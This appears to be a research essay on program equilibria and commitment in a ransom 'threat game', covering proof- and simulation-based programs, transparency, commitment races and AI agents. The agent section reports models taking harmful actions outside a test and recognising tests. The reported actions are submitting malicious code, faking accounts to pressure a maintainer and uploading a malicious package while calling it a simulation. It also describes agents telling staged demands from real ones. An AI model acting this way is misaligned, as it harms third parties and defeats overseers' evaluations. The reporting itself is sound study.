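The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses a version in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Without programs, both defect. But suppose each submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Both then get 3. If one player submitted a different program, the other player's program would defect, and the player who switched would get at most 1.

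R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard described this exact-match program in the 1980s. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz used the same idea to prove that programs can sustain any game outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could get if the others tried to minimize its payoff.

If programs cooperate only when their code matches exactly, two slightly different versions of the same program will defect against each other, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. Even an extra comment in the code would be enough to cause this.

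A more robust program searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none. Two copies of this program will cooperate with each other because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then by this theorem it can also prove P. Let P be the statement that the program cooperates with its copy. The system can prove from the program's code that a proof of P would make the program cooperate, and so make P true. It can therefore prove P, so both programs find a proof and cooperate. A real program has to stop searching at some length of proof, but the result still holds if the limit is large enough.

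A program's default when it finds no proof also matters. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) worked out what happens when a suspicious program, which defects unless it can prove the other will cooperate, meets a trusting one, which cooperates unless it can prove the other will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, so the two must act in opposite ways. The suspicious program cooperates only after proving that the other will, so it can't cooperate while the other defects. It therefore defects, and the trusting program cooperates.

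Simulation avoids the need for proofs. One program that uses it cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its move. If two copies of this program meet, each run may start another, but every run has a chance ε of ending the chain, so with ε at 5% the chain takes 20 runs on average. Always defecting against this program earns an average of 4ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 3ε, which is no more than the 3 earned by always cooperating if ε is at most 2/3.

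Oesterheld shows that the proof-based and simulation-based programs also cooperate with each other, but the exact-match program defects against both. Simulation is harder with three players, because each run may start two more, possibly without end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, which limit how deep the simulations go. They also prove that without shared random numbers, simulation can't achieve every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's theorem.

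### A refusal that the gang can read

In the threat game, the company's program decides whether to pay or refuse, and the gang's program decides whether to make a threat. Suppose the gang's program runs the company's program on a demand and threatens if and only if that program pays, and the company submits a one-line program that always refuses. The gang then makes no threat, and neither side could gain by changing its program. The gang would lose 2 by threatening anyway, and the company would lose 10 if its program paid.

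The gang's ability to read the program thus gives the company a reason to keep refusing, which it lacks when the gang can't see its policy and just expects refusal. Even if refusing costs 0.3 in legal fees, switching to paying would save only that 0.3 and cost 10.

But readable programs don't guarantee deterrence. If the gang's program threatens everyone and the company's always pays, neither side gains by changing its program alone. Duclaux and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of the ordinary game in which nobody randomises can be sustained in the same way, however much access the programs have to each other.

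Tennenholtz's theorem also allows outcomes in between. The company can refuse, which limits the gang to at most 0, and the gang can threaten, which makes the company lose at least 10. Programs can therefore sustain any achievable outcome in which the gang gets at least 0 and the company loses at most 10. For instance, the company's program might pay only if the gang's program threatens exactly half the time, while the gang's program threatens half the time if the company's program is the one that accepts this arrangement, and every time otherwise. On average, the gang then earns 5 and the company loses 5. Neither side gains by deviating, since the gang would earn at most 0 if it did and the company would lose at least 10.

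How the gang examines a program determines which mistakes it makes.

| Gang holds back if | Refusers it misreads | Yielders it misreads |
|---|---|---|
| the code matches a known refusing program | those with any other code | none |
| it finds a proof of refusal | those whose refusal it can't prove | none |
| a copy refuses a staged demand | those whose copy behaves differently | those that recognise the staging |

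Like a public register of penalty contracts, matching and proof never lead the gang to mistake a yielder for a refuser, so it can trust a "will refuse" reading however rare refusers are. Exact matching is also less fragile here than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both players have to submit the same text, because the company only has to copy a refusing program that the gang already recognises.

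The gang may find it hard to prove that the company will refuse, even if the company is certain to. Suppose the company's program looks for a proof, up to a million characters long, that paying is the only way to save the company, and refuses if it finds none. To prove that the company will refuse, the gang has to prove that this search fails. Duclaux and colleagues show that proving a search has failed can take a longer proof than the search allowed, and how much longer is an open question. A gang with the same million-character limit might therefore find no proof and threaten the company. If the program instead refuses unconditionally, the gang can prove in a few lines that it will refuse.

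### Seeing part of a program

A gang will often see only part of the company's program. Duclaux and colleagues model this with a transparency map, written τ. If the company submits program π, the gang's program receives a belief τ(π), which assigns a probability to each program the company might have submitted. Under full transparency, τ(π) gives probability 1 to π itself. With no transparency, τ(π) is the same for every π. A given program always produces the same belief, without random noise. The gang makes mistakes because different programs can produce the same belief, as they do with a coarse model.

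Learning more about a program doesn't always help the gang predict whether it will refuse. Suppose companies use eight equally common programs, one for each combination of response (refuse or pay), programming language (one of two) and length (long or short). If the gang learns a program's language and length, it narrows the eight to two, one that refuses and one that pays, so it still puts the chance of refusal at 1/2 and threatens everyone. If it learns only how the program responds to demands, it narrows the eight to four but predicts refusal perfectly.

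Duclaux and colleagues prove when partial information makes no difference to the possible outcomes. A player has undetectable deviations if, for every program π that it might submit, every belief μ that its program might receive and every action x, there is some program ρ such that

τ(ρ) = τ(π) and ρ(μ) = x,

where τ is the map through which the other player sees it. In other words, the player can always substitute a program that looks the same and does something else. If both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of program equilibria without randomisation are exactly the equilibria without randomisation of the ordinary game.

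To see why, suppose that in a program equilibrium one player's action is not its best reply to the other's. That player could switch to a program that looks the same but plays the best reply. The other program would receive the same belief and act as before, so the player would gain by switching, and the original programs could not have been an equilibrium. Conversely, programs that always play their part of an ordinary equilibrium form a program equilibrium, because neither responds to the belief it receives.

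If the gang knows only the language and length of the company's program, the company could switch from refusing to paying without the gang noticing. Likewise, if the company learns nothing about the gang's program, the gang could change what it does without the company noticing. When both conditions hold, the threat game has the same two outcomes as it would if neither side could see anything about the other's program: either the gang threatens and the company pays, or the company refuses and the gang stays away.

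The theorem doesn't rule out an outcome without threats, but in that outcome the gang stays away because it already expects refusal, and nothing it sees supports that expectation. The outcome disappears if refusing also costs 0.3 in legal fees. Paying is then better whether or not the gang makes a threat, so every company pays and the gang threatens them all.

One recognisable program is enough to change this. Suppose there is a refusing program that no paying program can resemble, perhaps because the gang can verify its exact code, and the gang spares only companies that use it. A company that uses this program loses 0.3 in fees, while one that uses any paying program loses 10. The company is safe even if the gang can't tell any other programs apart.

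The paper also includes experiments on how much transparency cooperation needs, using eight programs and the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs above, with 1 subtracted from each. With full transparency, there are three groups of equilibria. Both players always cooperate in the first, always defect in the second, and both cooperate with probability 11/18 in the third. Duclaux and colleagues then simulated populations in which programs that earned more became more common. Every population ended up fully cooperative.

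Duclaux and colleagues model partial transparency with a map that gives a program some information about the other program's identity. They tried some maps that reveal how similarly the programs behave and others that reveal how similar their code is. They measure transparency as the share of uncertainty about the other program's identity that the map removes. A program cooperates only if it assigns a probability of at least α, which they call caution, to the other being a program it would cooperate with.

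At a caution of 0.5, full cooperation became possible once the behavioural map removed 14% of the uncertainty, or the code map 7%. At a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium with the behavioural map was mutual defection at 47% transparency, but at 48% a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. At a caution of 1, cooperation required full transparency. (These results rest on an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still produces full cooperation, but there is no single threshold.)

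The gang holds back only if the chance of refusal is at least 5/6, so its rule resembles a caution of 5/6. The gang's behaviour changes just as abruptly, and the gang needs better information as the required probability rises. But the 48% figure doesn't carry over, because it depends on the eight programs and on what the map shows about them.

### Seeing only a similarity score

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, study programs that get even less information about each other. Each receives a single noisy number showing how different the two programs are. In the simplest example, each player chooses a threshold θ, and the number is the distance between the two thresholds plus noise. Each program cooperates if the number is at most its own θ.

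Suppose the noise is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and both players choose a threshold of 1. The thresholds don't differ, so the number never exceeds 1 and both always cooperate. If one player lowers its threshold to 0.9, the distance becomes 0.1. That player then cooperates 80% of the time and the other 90%. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs above, defecting is worth 1 to the defector and cooperating is worth 3 to the other player. The player who lowered the threshold gains 0.2 × 1 from its own defections but loses 0.1 × 3 from the other player's, which leaves it 0.1 worse off.

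More noise of this kind doesn't reduce cooperation. If the noise runs from 0 to 100, thresholds of 100 still sustain full cooperation. To defect 20 percentage points more often, a player now has to lower its threshold by 10 instead of 0.1, so the difference it reveals grows in proportion to the noise.

But full cooperation requires an upper limit on the noise. If there is no limit, as with a bell curve, each program always has some chance of receiving a number above its threshold. In a version where cooperating is worth 2 to the other player, equilibrium thresholds can't be higher than the peak of the bell curve, so each player cooperates at most half the time.

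Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues also trained neural networks to play a more complex version. Networks that started from random settings and learned only by responding to each other ended up defecting in all 26 runs. In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well both against a copy of itself and against random opponents. In 26 of these, the networks settled into partial cooperation. The average score over the 28 runs was −2.77, where full cooperation gives −1 and mutual defection −5.

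The gang could score how closely a company's program resembles a known refuser's, but more noise in the score would then make it harder to tell whether the company will refuse. A company can switch from refusing to paying by changing one line, and the effect of that change on the score doesn't grow with the noise. If the score compares answers to thousands of general questions, the switch will barely affect it.

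Language models' choices don't seem to depend on whether a similarity score is relevant. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine models how similar they were to another player and had them play a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Six always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, becoming fully cooperative somewhere between 60% and 80%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, its highest rate, and never at 100%.

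The researchers then told five of the models where the score came from. It made little difference whether the source was a test of moral judgement, a personality questionnaire or a set of exam questions. When the score came from coin tosses or die rolls, only two models treated it as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time when the score was 100%. A gang that relied on such a model could spare or threaten companies because of a number unrelated to ransom.

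### What access to an AI agent reveals

Suppose the company's program is an AI agent, a language model with instructions, memory and software tools. A gang that steals the model's weights, the numbers set by training, may still lack other parts of the agent. Kundu and colleagues note that an exact copy also needs the same instructions and surrounding software. If the company's commitment is an instruction never to pay, a gang with only the weights can learn only what the model would do without that instruction.

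Weights are also hard to analyse. According to Cooper and colleagues, it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. Using a second network to read the weights is difficult too, because its input would have to be at least as large as the first network. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues knew of no general-purpose network trained to read another's weights. In practice, the gang would probably have to run the agent and watch what it does.

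A complete copy of the agent is the best evidence the gang could have, but the agent may be unreliable. Suppose that it follows its instruction never to pay only 80% of the time, at random, and pays otherwise. A gang that knows this rate exactly still gains an average of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 2 = 0.4 by threatening, so it threatens, and the company loses 26 on average. If the agent followed the instruction 90% of the time, the gang would hold back. A single run can't distinguish the two agents. A hundred runs usually could, but the gang would do them only if they were cheap enough to be worth it.

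With black-box access, the gang can only send the agent messages and read its replies. Duclaux and colleagues point out that a program observed only on certain test inputs can do anything on other inputs without detection. Tests can therefore deter the gang only if the agent can't distinguish them from real demands. A company could exploit this by telling its agent to refuse demands that look staged and pay the rest.

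The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests, Claude Mythos Preview privately considered the possibility that it was being tested. It did so more often in some unusual situations, such as tests of whether it would resist being shut down.

Suppose a yielding agent recognised 29% of staged demands and refused all of them, while a refusing agent refused every demand. (This is pessimistic, because a model that wonders whether it is in a test may still behave normally.) A refusal in one test would then have a likelihood ratio of 1/0.29, or 3.4. The gang needs a ratio of 5 if half of companies refuse and 20 if a fifth do. Refusals in two independent tests would give a combined ratio of 11.9, and refusals in three would give 41. But if the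 agent recognised the same clue every time, further tests would add nothing.

The gang might also have its own model predict what the company's agent will do. Kundu and colleagues tested something close to this. They showed models another model's answers and reasoning, and asked how similar the two models were. The models usually answered that they were very similar, even on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard academic questions on which their answers often differed.

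The models achieved about 62% of the possible gain from cooperation when the researchers used the models' own judgements of similarity. When the researchers instead computed similarity from how often the exam answers agreed, the models defected almost every time and achieved only about 2%. The models also gave lower similarity ratings when they saw only the answers without the reasoning, so plausible explanations seem to make another model look more similar than it is.

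A gang's agent may assume that the company's agent is like itself, and predict what that agent will do by working out what it would do in the same position. The prediction might be right if both agents run on the same model with similar instructions. But changing the instructions of the company's agent would not change what the gang's agent would do, so the prediction has a responsiveness of zero.

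Asking the agent directly is the easiest method, but a cybersecurity test shows how unreliable it can be. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) set Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 had internet access, ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that the company deploys with its general-release models, and in 9 of 43 runs took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

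Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, recreated the test in simulation and separately asked Mythos 5 about the situation. The model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was especially pronounced in Mythos 5.

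This finding shows that a gang can't safely infer what an agent will do from its opinions. An agent might say that paying ransom only encourages criminals and then pay to get the ordering system back online. The finding doesn't show how well models predict their own behaviour, because the model was judging whether an attack would do harm.

A threatener that can read the agent's private reasoning may still be unable to predict whether it will refuse. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of a simulation and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. Anthropic reports another incident in which the model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation while it worked to upload a malicious package to a public software repository, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. An agent that mistook a real demand for a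 test might refuse because it thought nothing was at stake, or give in for the same reason.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model says it believes the situation is simulated. The gang should likewise give more weight to what a copy does with a staged demand than to what it says it would do. The company needs to run the same test before relying on its agent to refuse. If the agent says it will refuse but then pays, a gang that runs a copy will find out, and a company that hasn't run the test may learn it only when the gang makes its demand.

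## What if the threatener does not look, or commits first?

A gang that could run an exact copy of the company's agent may choose not to. It may also run the copy, learn that the company will refuse, and threaten the company anyway. In both cases the gang is an unresponsive threatener, because the company's policy has no effect on whether the gang makes a threat.

Some threateners, such as criminals who attack whichever network they can get into, don't respond to a target's commitment to refuse because they have no way to predict it. Others can make a prediction but can't safely act on it, because refusers are so rare that a prediction of refusal is too likely to be wrong.

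### How many unresponsive threateners can a refuser afford?

Suppose that a share u of the gangs that consider the company are unresponsive, and that the rest act on readings with accuracy q. A refuser then faces a threat with probability u + (1 − u)(1 − q), and a yielder with probability u + (1 − u)q. Refusing is at least as good as yielding if

[u + (1 − u)(1 − q)]D ≤ [u + (1 − u)q]L,

and solving for q gives

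q ≥ (D − uL) / ((1 − u)(D + L)).

With D = 30 and L = 10, the accuracy required of the responsive gangs rises quickly.

| Unresponsive share (u) | Accuracy required of the rest | Refuser's loss if the rest are 90% accurate | Yielder's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 3 | 9 |
| 10% | 80.6% | 5.7 | 9.1 |
| 20% | 87.5% | 8.4 | 9.2 |
| 30% | 96.4% | 11.1 | 9.3 |
| 33.3% | 100% | 12 | 9.3 |
| 40% | no accuracy is enough | 13.8 | 9.4 |

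Even if the responsive gangs never made a mistake, a refuser would lose uD on average, while a yielder would lose L. Refusing therefore costs more than yielding whenever u exceeds L/D, which is one third here. If a week offline cost the company 90 instead of 30, that threshold would be one ninth.

Each gang counts in proportion to how often it considers the company, and a gang that skips the research can consider more targets. Suppose one gang in ten is unresponsive but considers five times as many companies as each of the others. It accounts for 5/14 of the threats a yielder might face, or 35.7%, which is above the ceiling.

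### Staying ignorant on purpose

If refusing is pointless against unresponsive gangs, a gang might gain by becoming unresponsive. A company that faced only such gangs would do better to pay. On this argument, a commitment to refuse fails against any blackmailer who has committed to ignoring it.

*Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, a review of Schelling's book, quotes his remark that a firm can use a debt-collection agency to be "unavailable to hear pleas or threats". A gang could do something similar with software that sends demands, attacks anyone who hasn't paid by the deadline, and accepts no messages. Targets can use the tactic too. The reviewer once blocked the calls and emails of someone who kept making threats, and reports that it worked.

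*Learning to Make Strategic Moves* (Poulsen, 2007) reports an experiment at the University of Copenhagen that tested whether people learn to avoid information for strategic reasons. One player demanded a share of 100 points, and then a second player did the same. If the demands added up to more than 100, both players got nothing, so a second player who saw a demand for 65 could do no better than ask for 35. In one version, the second player decided in advance whether to see the first player's demand, and the first player learned of this decision before making the demand. In another version, the first player did not learn of the decision.

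| Second player's average earnings | Chose not to look | Chose to look |
|---|---|---|
| First player knew the decision | 46.3 | 31.2 |
| First player didn't know | 21.4 | 33.7 |

When first players could see that the second player had chosen not to look, they asked for exactly half in 90% of cases. Second players took time to see the advantage of not looking. More than 60% chose to look at the start of the 15 rounds, but fewer than 15% did by the end. The published version, *Do people make strategic commitments?* (Poulsen and Roos, 2010), also reports that people learned to avoid the information only after a substantial time.

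Ignorance paid only when the other player knew about it. A gang that secretly ignores its readings gives companies no reason to stop refusing.

The gang also loses C every time it threatens a refuser. If it could read companies with 90% accuracy, ignoring those readings would cost it money once more than 35.7% of companies refused. Not reading them could still be worthwhile if it persuaded some companies to give up refusing. When half refuse, the gang earns 0.4 less per company by not reading. It gains 12 from each company that switches to paying, so it would recover the loss if 3.3% of companies switched. But once more than five sixths of the companies on the list have bound themselves irrevocably to refuse, a gang that doesn't read companies can't break even, because those companies can't switch.

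Gangs, like refusers, have a free-rider problem. A gang responsible for 1% of threats can raise u by only one percentage point, so its ignorance will rarely change any company's policy. It bears the whole cost of attacking refusers, but if companies started paying, other gangs would collect most of the money. Deliberate ignorance makes more sense for a gang that dominates its market, or for a group of gangs that can act together.

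### When looking costs something

A gang may also decide not to look because looking costs money. Suppose it can pay k for a perfect reading of one company. If it would otherwise threaten everyone, the reading saves it C for each refuser, or ρC per company on average. If it would otherwise threaten nobody, the reading earns it G for each yielder, or (1 − ρ)G per company on average. It therefore looks only if k is less than both amounts.

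With k = 0.5, the gang looks only if between 25% and 95% of companies refuse. If fewer refuse, it threatens every company without looking, and if more refuse, it threatens none. A perfect reading is worth at most 1.67, when five sixths of companies refuse, so the gang never buys a reading that costs more than that.

If the gang is certain what companies will do, it won't pay anything to look. As Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer explain, Várdy (2004) showed that in games like Bagwell's, even a tiny fee for looking therefore removes the whole advantage of committing first in every equilibrium where nobody randomises. The follower doesn't pay because it thinks it already knows what the leader will do, and the leader has no reason to commit because it knows nobody will look. The outcome is the same as if looking were impossible. When the fee is low, there is also an equilibrium in which the leader randomises,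 the follower sometimes pays to look, and commitment keeps its value.

The advantage can also return if people sometimes make mistakes. *The Fragility of Commitment* finds this for models of limited rationality, in which players usually choose the better option. A follower who expects mistakes can learn something by looking. For example, if 5% of companies refused by mistake, a perfect reading would be worth 0.1 per company to the gang.

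The value of commitment also depends on what the follower can see. In *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (2007), Morgan and Várdy compare a follower who can pay to see how hard a rival has worked with one who can pay to see how effective that work was. Commitment loses all its value in the first case, whatever the fee, but keeps all of it in the second if the fee is small enough. The follower may be able to predict a rival's effort without looking, but the results of that effort depend partly on luck. Similarly, a gang that thought it knew every company's ransom policy might still pay to find out whose backups worked.

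Morgan and Várdy also ran an experiment in 2004. According to Poulsen, followers paid to look less often as the fee rose, and leaders kept their advantage when the fee was low. Players' overall behaviour didn't match the equilibrium in which the leader randomises, so the experiment is better evidence that commitment has value than that this equilibrium explains why.

In these models the follower either pays for perfect information or gets none. Pelosse's *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* instead lets the follower choose how precise a signal to buy, and perfect precision is infinitely expensive. The model covers contests such as lawsuits and elections, in which two sides spend effort to win a prize. If the leader is the stronger side, there is an equilibrium in which it randomises its effort and the follower buys an imperfect signal. The leader then earns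 more than it would if the follower could observe its effort perfectly for free. But there are still equilibria without randomisation, and in those the leader gains nothing from commitment.

Being able to choose the precision wouldn't lead the gang to buy a cheap, rough reading. If half of companies refuse, a reading with accuracy q is worth

ρqC − (1 − ρ)(1 − q)G = 6q − 5

per company. It is worth nothing up to the gang's threshold of 83.3%, and 0.7 at 95%. The gang will therefore buy a good reading or none at all.

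The company can take on the work of showing its commitment to the intruder. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer point out that a commitment can work even if the follower isn't curious about it, as long as the follower can't avoid seeing it. A company could put its penalty contract on the login page that any intruder has to pass, just as the trucks in Schelling's example carry a sign about their locks.

### Paying to simulate the target

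*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to simulate another and learn exactly what it will do. In the main example, Alice considers letting a company's AI manage her $100,000. If the AI cooperates, she and the company gain $25,000 each. If it defects, she loses the $100,000. She can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI and find out which it will do.

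Alice can't simulate the AI every time in equilibrium, because it would then always cooperate and she would be wasting her money. She also can't always trust it blindly, because it would then defect. In the equilibrium with simulation, the AI defects 7% of the time, which makes the simulation worth exactly its price. Alice simulates five times in six and otherwise trusts blindly. On average she gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000, whereas without simulation she would have walked away.

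If the simulation became cheaper, the AI would defect less often, but Alice wouldn't simulate more often. The threat game has a similar equilibrium when each commitment costs 0.3 in legal fees. With k = 0.5, 95% of companies refuse, and the gang looks at 3% of companies and threatens any yielders it finds. A yielder loses 0.3 on average (3% of 10), the same as a refuser's fee. If k fell to 0.1, 99% of companies would refuse and the gang would still look at 3%. Nearly all companies can therefore keep refusing even when the gang seldom looks.

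But companies may not end up refusing, even if the gang can easily simulate them. Kovařík and colleagues prove that any equilibrium without randomisation remains an equilibrium when simulation becomes available, unless someone pays the simulator to use it. If every company pays up and the gang threatens them all, the gang has no reason to start simulating them.

A subsidy would change that, because a gang that earned money by looking would always look, and companies would then do best to refuse. The gang would be worse off than if it couldn't look. In one of the paper's examples, the simulator gets 2 if it can't look and 1 if it must respond to what it sees, so it again has a motive for deliberate ignorance, even when looking is free. The paper assumes that a player who simulates always makes the best response to what it finds, which rules out a gang that looks and threatens anyway.

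Simulation is less useful if it reveals only how likely each action is. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) considers a robot that asks Alice for $100,000. She gains $20,000 if it cooperates and loses the $100,000 if it defects. Once she has paid for a simulation, she can't get the fee back, so she will trust any robot that cooperates at least five times in six. The robot's owner has no reason to make it cooperate more often than that. But at that rate, trusting the robot earns her nothing on average. She would not recover the fee, so she doesn't simulate, and no deal is made. A company that faces some unresponsive gangs is similarly tempted to let its agent pay one demand in six.

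### Commitment races

If a commitment to threaten and a commitment to refuse can each defeat a party that hasn't yet committed, both sides have a reason to commit first. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo describes this in *The Commitment Races problem*, which concerns agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Kokotajlo calls such agents both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who might give in and give in to any threat that is credible enough. Whoever commits first can therefore largely control what the other does.

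"First" refers to the order in which the agents learn about each other, not the order in time. If the company has already decided to refuse no matter what it learns about the gang, it has moved first in this sense, even if the gang made its commitment a year earlier.

The payoffs in the threat game determine how likely each side must be to commit first for commitment to be worthwhile. If the gang binds itself to threaten everyone, a company that learns of this before fixing its own policy pays 10, while one that has already bound itself to refuse costs the gang 2. If the gang would otherwise earn nothing, binding itself is worthwhile when its chance of being first is above one sixth. If the company binds itself to refuse, it loses nothing when the gang learns in time, but loses 30 when the gang has already bound itself. Since paying would cost the company 10, binding itself is worthwhile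 when the chance that the gang learns in time is above two thirds. These thresholds are the cut-off share and the L/D ceiling in another form.

The worst outcome comes when both sides commit without knowing about the other's commitment. The gang attacks and the company refuses, so the gang loses 2 and the company loses 30. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve early on to punish bullies. One counts a demand as bullying if it exceeds what a standard formula for fair bargaining would give, and the other uses a different formula. When they meet years later, each sees the other as a bully, and they go to war.

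Kokotajlo argues that even agents clever enough to foresee this may choose bad commitments, because they are under pressure to commit before thinking. A commitment influences only those who haven't yet made theirs, so each agent gains by going early, even though agents would collectively gain by learning more first. Kokotajlo also argues that devastating threats may not be as rare among AIs as they are among people, because an AI could bind itself by altering its own code, could prove this to others more easily, and might care less about its reputation. He isn't certain that the problem is big.

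### Is refusing any more natural than threatening?

A program that threatens whatever its target does is as simple as one that refuses whatever the threatener does. Nothing in the logic of commitment favours refusing, so an argument that a rational target would commit to refusing seems to support equally well the conclusion that a rational threatener would commit to threatening.

This objection is correct, though incomplete, because each policy sustains itself once it is widespread, as in the two equilibria of the threat game. The payoffs don't favor the company either, since it would lose much more from a clash than the gang would.

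A company could try to remove the incentive by paying unresponsive gangs that would have threatened everyone anyway and refusing those that made themselves unresponsive in order to be paid. No gang would then gain by binding itself. But the company, rather than the gang, would now need an accurate prediction, and a gang that had chosen to be unresponsive would try to look as if it had always been that way.

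### Can updateless agents escape the race?

An updateless agent chooses its policy as described earlier, using the beliefs it started with, and keeps to that policy whatever it learns. Its actions can still depend on new information if the policy provides for that. An updateless company might decide at the outset to refuse all demands, and it would still refuse after learning that the gang had bound itself to attack.

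Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that such an agent doesn't need to avoid information. It responds to each discovery as its earlier self would have wanted, so learning about the gang's commitment can't trap it into paying. The exception would be if someone punished the agent specifically for having learned something, and Yudkowsky thinks that anyone who did so should end up worse off for it. On this view, rational agents wouldn't make the mistake of racing to commit before they learn too much.

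Martín Soto, who disputes that updatelessness solves such problems, agrees that updateless agents can learn. But he argues that it is hard to decide in advance which information should affect their actions. An agent that responds to more information can adapt better, but it also gives others more ways to exploit it. How an agent should make this tradeoff depends on its initial beliefs, so agents with different beliefs may adopt policies that clash.

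In the threat game, suppose an updateless company starts out believing that 20% of gangs have bound themselves to threaten everyone and that the rest predict perfectly. It expects to lose 6 on average by refusing and 10 by paying, so it adopts a policy of refusing. An updateless gang starts out believing that half of companies are bound to refuse and that the others will pay a gang that ignores refusals. It expects to earn 4 per company by threatening everyone, and nothing by sparing refusers, because it thinks all companies would then refuse. Both policies are sensible given those beliefs, but when the two meet, the gang loses 2 and the company loses 30. Neither would have acted differently if it had studied the other first.

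Yudkowsky expects very intelligent agents to find a way to avoid outcomes that are worse for everyone. Soto doubts that intelligence is enough, because the problem gets harder as the other side becomes more capable, just as a better Go player finds it no easier to beat a copy of itself. Smarter agents would be better at cooperating, but also at finding ways to take a little more.

An agent could compromise by letting its own calculations, but not its observations of the world, change its policy. It would then never have a reason to stop thinking. Soto objects that the line between calculation and observation isn't sharp, and that an agent can't be sure others will follow the same rule. If the company revises its policy after working out that the gang will attack regardless, a gang that refuses to revise its own policy wins the race to commit.

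Yudkowsky's argument shows that the company can look at the gang's commitment without having to give in, but not that the gang will give way. The company has to judge how likely that is before it settles on a policy. With the same payoffs as before, it should refuse only if it expects at least two thirds of gangs to give way when they can foresee a refusal.

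## What should a target do if it expects to be modelled only roughly?

A company that doubts whether gangs will foresee its refusal has more options than always refusing or always paying. It can pay occasionally, or refuse only the gangs that can predict it. It can also make its policy easier to predict, limit the damage an attack does, or give gangs something harmless to threaten.

Suppose half the companies on the list refuse. Some gangs can't predict which companies will refuse and threaten them all, while the rest predict with 90% accuracy and act on their predictions. The table shows a company's average loss per gang that considers threatening it.

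| Policy | 20% of gangs can't predict | 40% of gangs can't predict |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | 9.2 | 9.4 |
| Always refuse | 8.4 | 13.8 |
| Refuse, but pay one threat in 15 | 8.0 | 13.2 |
| Refuse only gangs that can predict | 4.4 | 5.8 |
| The same, if those gangs all pass as unable to predict | 10 | 10 |

Always refusing is the easiest of these policies for a gang to recognise, but the company loses 30 every time a gang misreads the policy or doesn't check it.

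### Giving in occasionally

Let y be the probability that the company pays when threatened. A gang that knows y can't profit from a threat if the chance of refusal is at least the cut-off share, so the company needs

y ≤ C/(G + C).

With G = 10 and C = 2, the company can pay one threat in six. It then loses 26.7 on average when a gang threatens it, instead of 30.

Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed a similar rule for the ultimatum game. Suppose two players divide $10, and the responder considers an even split fair. If the proposer offers only $4, the responder should accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, so that the proposer, who would keep $6, expects slightly less than the $5 from a fair offer. The responder can accept most unfair offers and still deter them because the proposer gives up a fair $5 to make one. A gang gives up nothing by making a threat, so the company has to refuse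 far more often to deter it.

How often it can pay depends mainly on what a refusal costs the threatener.

| Threatener's loss from a refusal (C) | Highest safe chance of paying | Target's average loss when threatened |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.0% | 29.6 |
| 2 | 16.7% | 26.7 |
| 10 | 50% | 20 |
| 100 | 90.9% | 11.8 |

Giving in occasionally helps most when a clash would hurt both sides badly, as when two drivers head straight for each other. It barely helps a company facing a gang that loses little by attacking.

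The company must pay less often if the gang has only a rough estimate of y, the company's chance of paying. If the gang may overestimate y by 0.1, the company has to keep y at or below 0.067, or one threat in 15, which saves it only 1.3 per threat. If the gang may overestimate y by more than one sixth, even a company that never pays may fail to deter it.

Imperfect readings have much the same effect. If half the companies refuse and readings are 90% accurate, one in ten companies read as refusers is a yielder. If the refusers also pay with probability y, the gang's chance of payment from a company it reads as a refuser is 0.1 + 0.9y, so y can't exceed 7.4% if the gang is to be deterred. At 83.3% accuracy, y must be zero.

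A threatener with a rough model of its target may also mistake an occasional payment for weakness. A company that pays each time with probability one in six has a 52% chance of having paid at least once after four threats, and a gang that classifies anyone who has ever paid as a yielder will then threaten it. The company has to commit to those odds, for example by letting an outside party make the random draw.

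### Refusing only gangs that can predict

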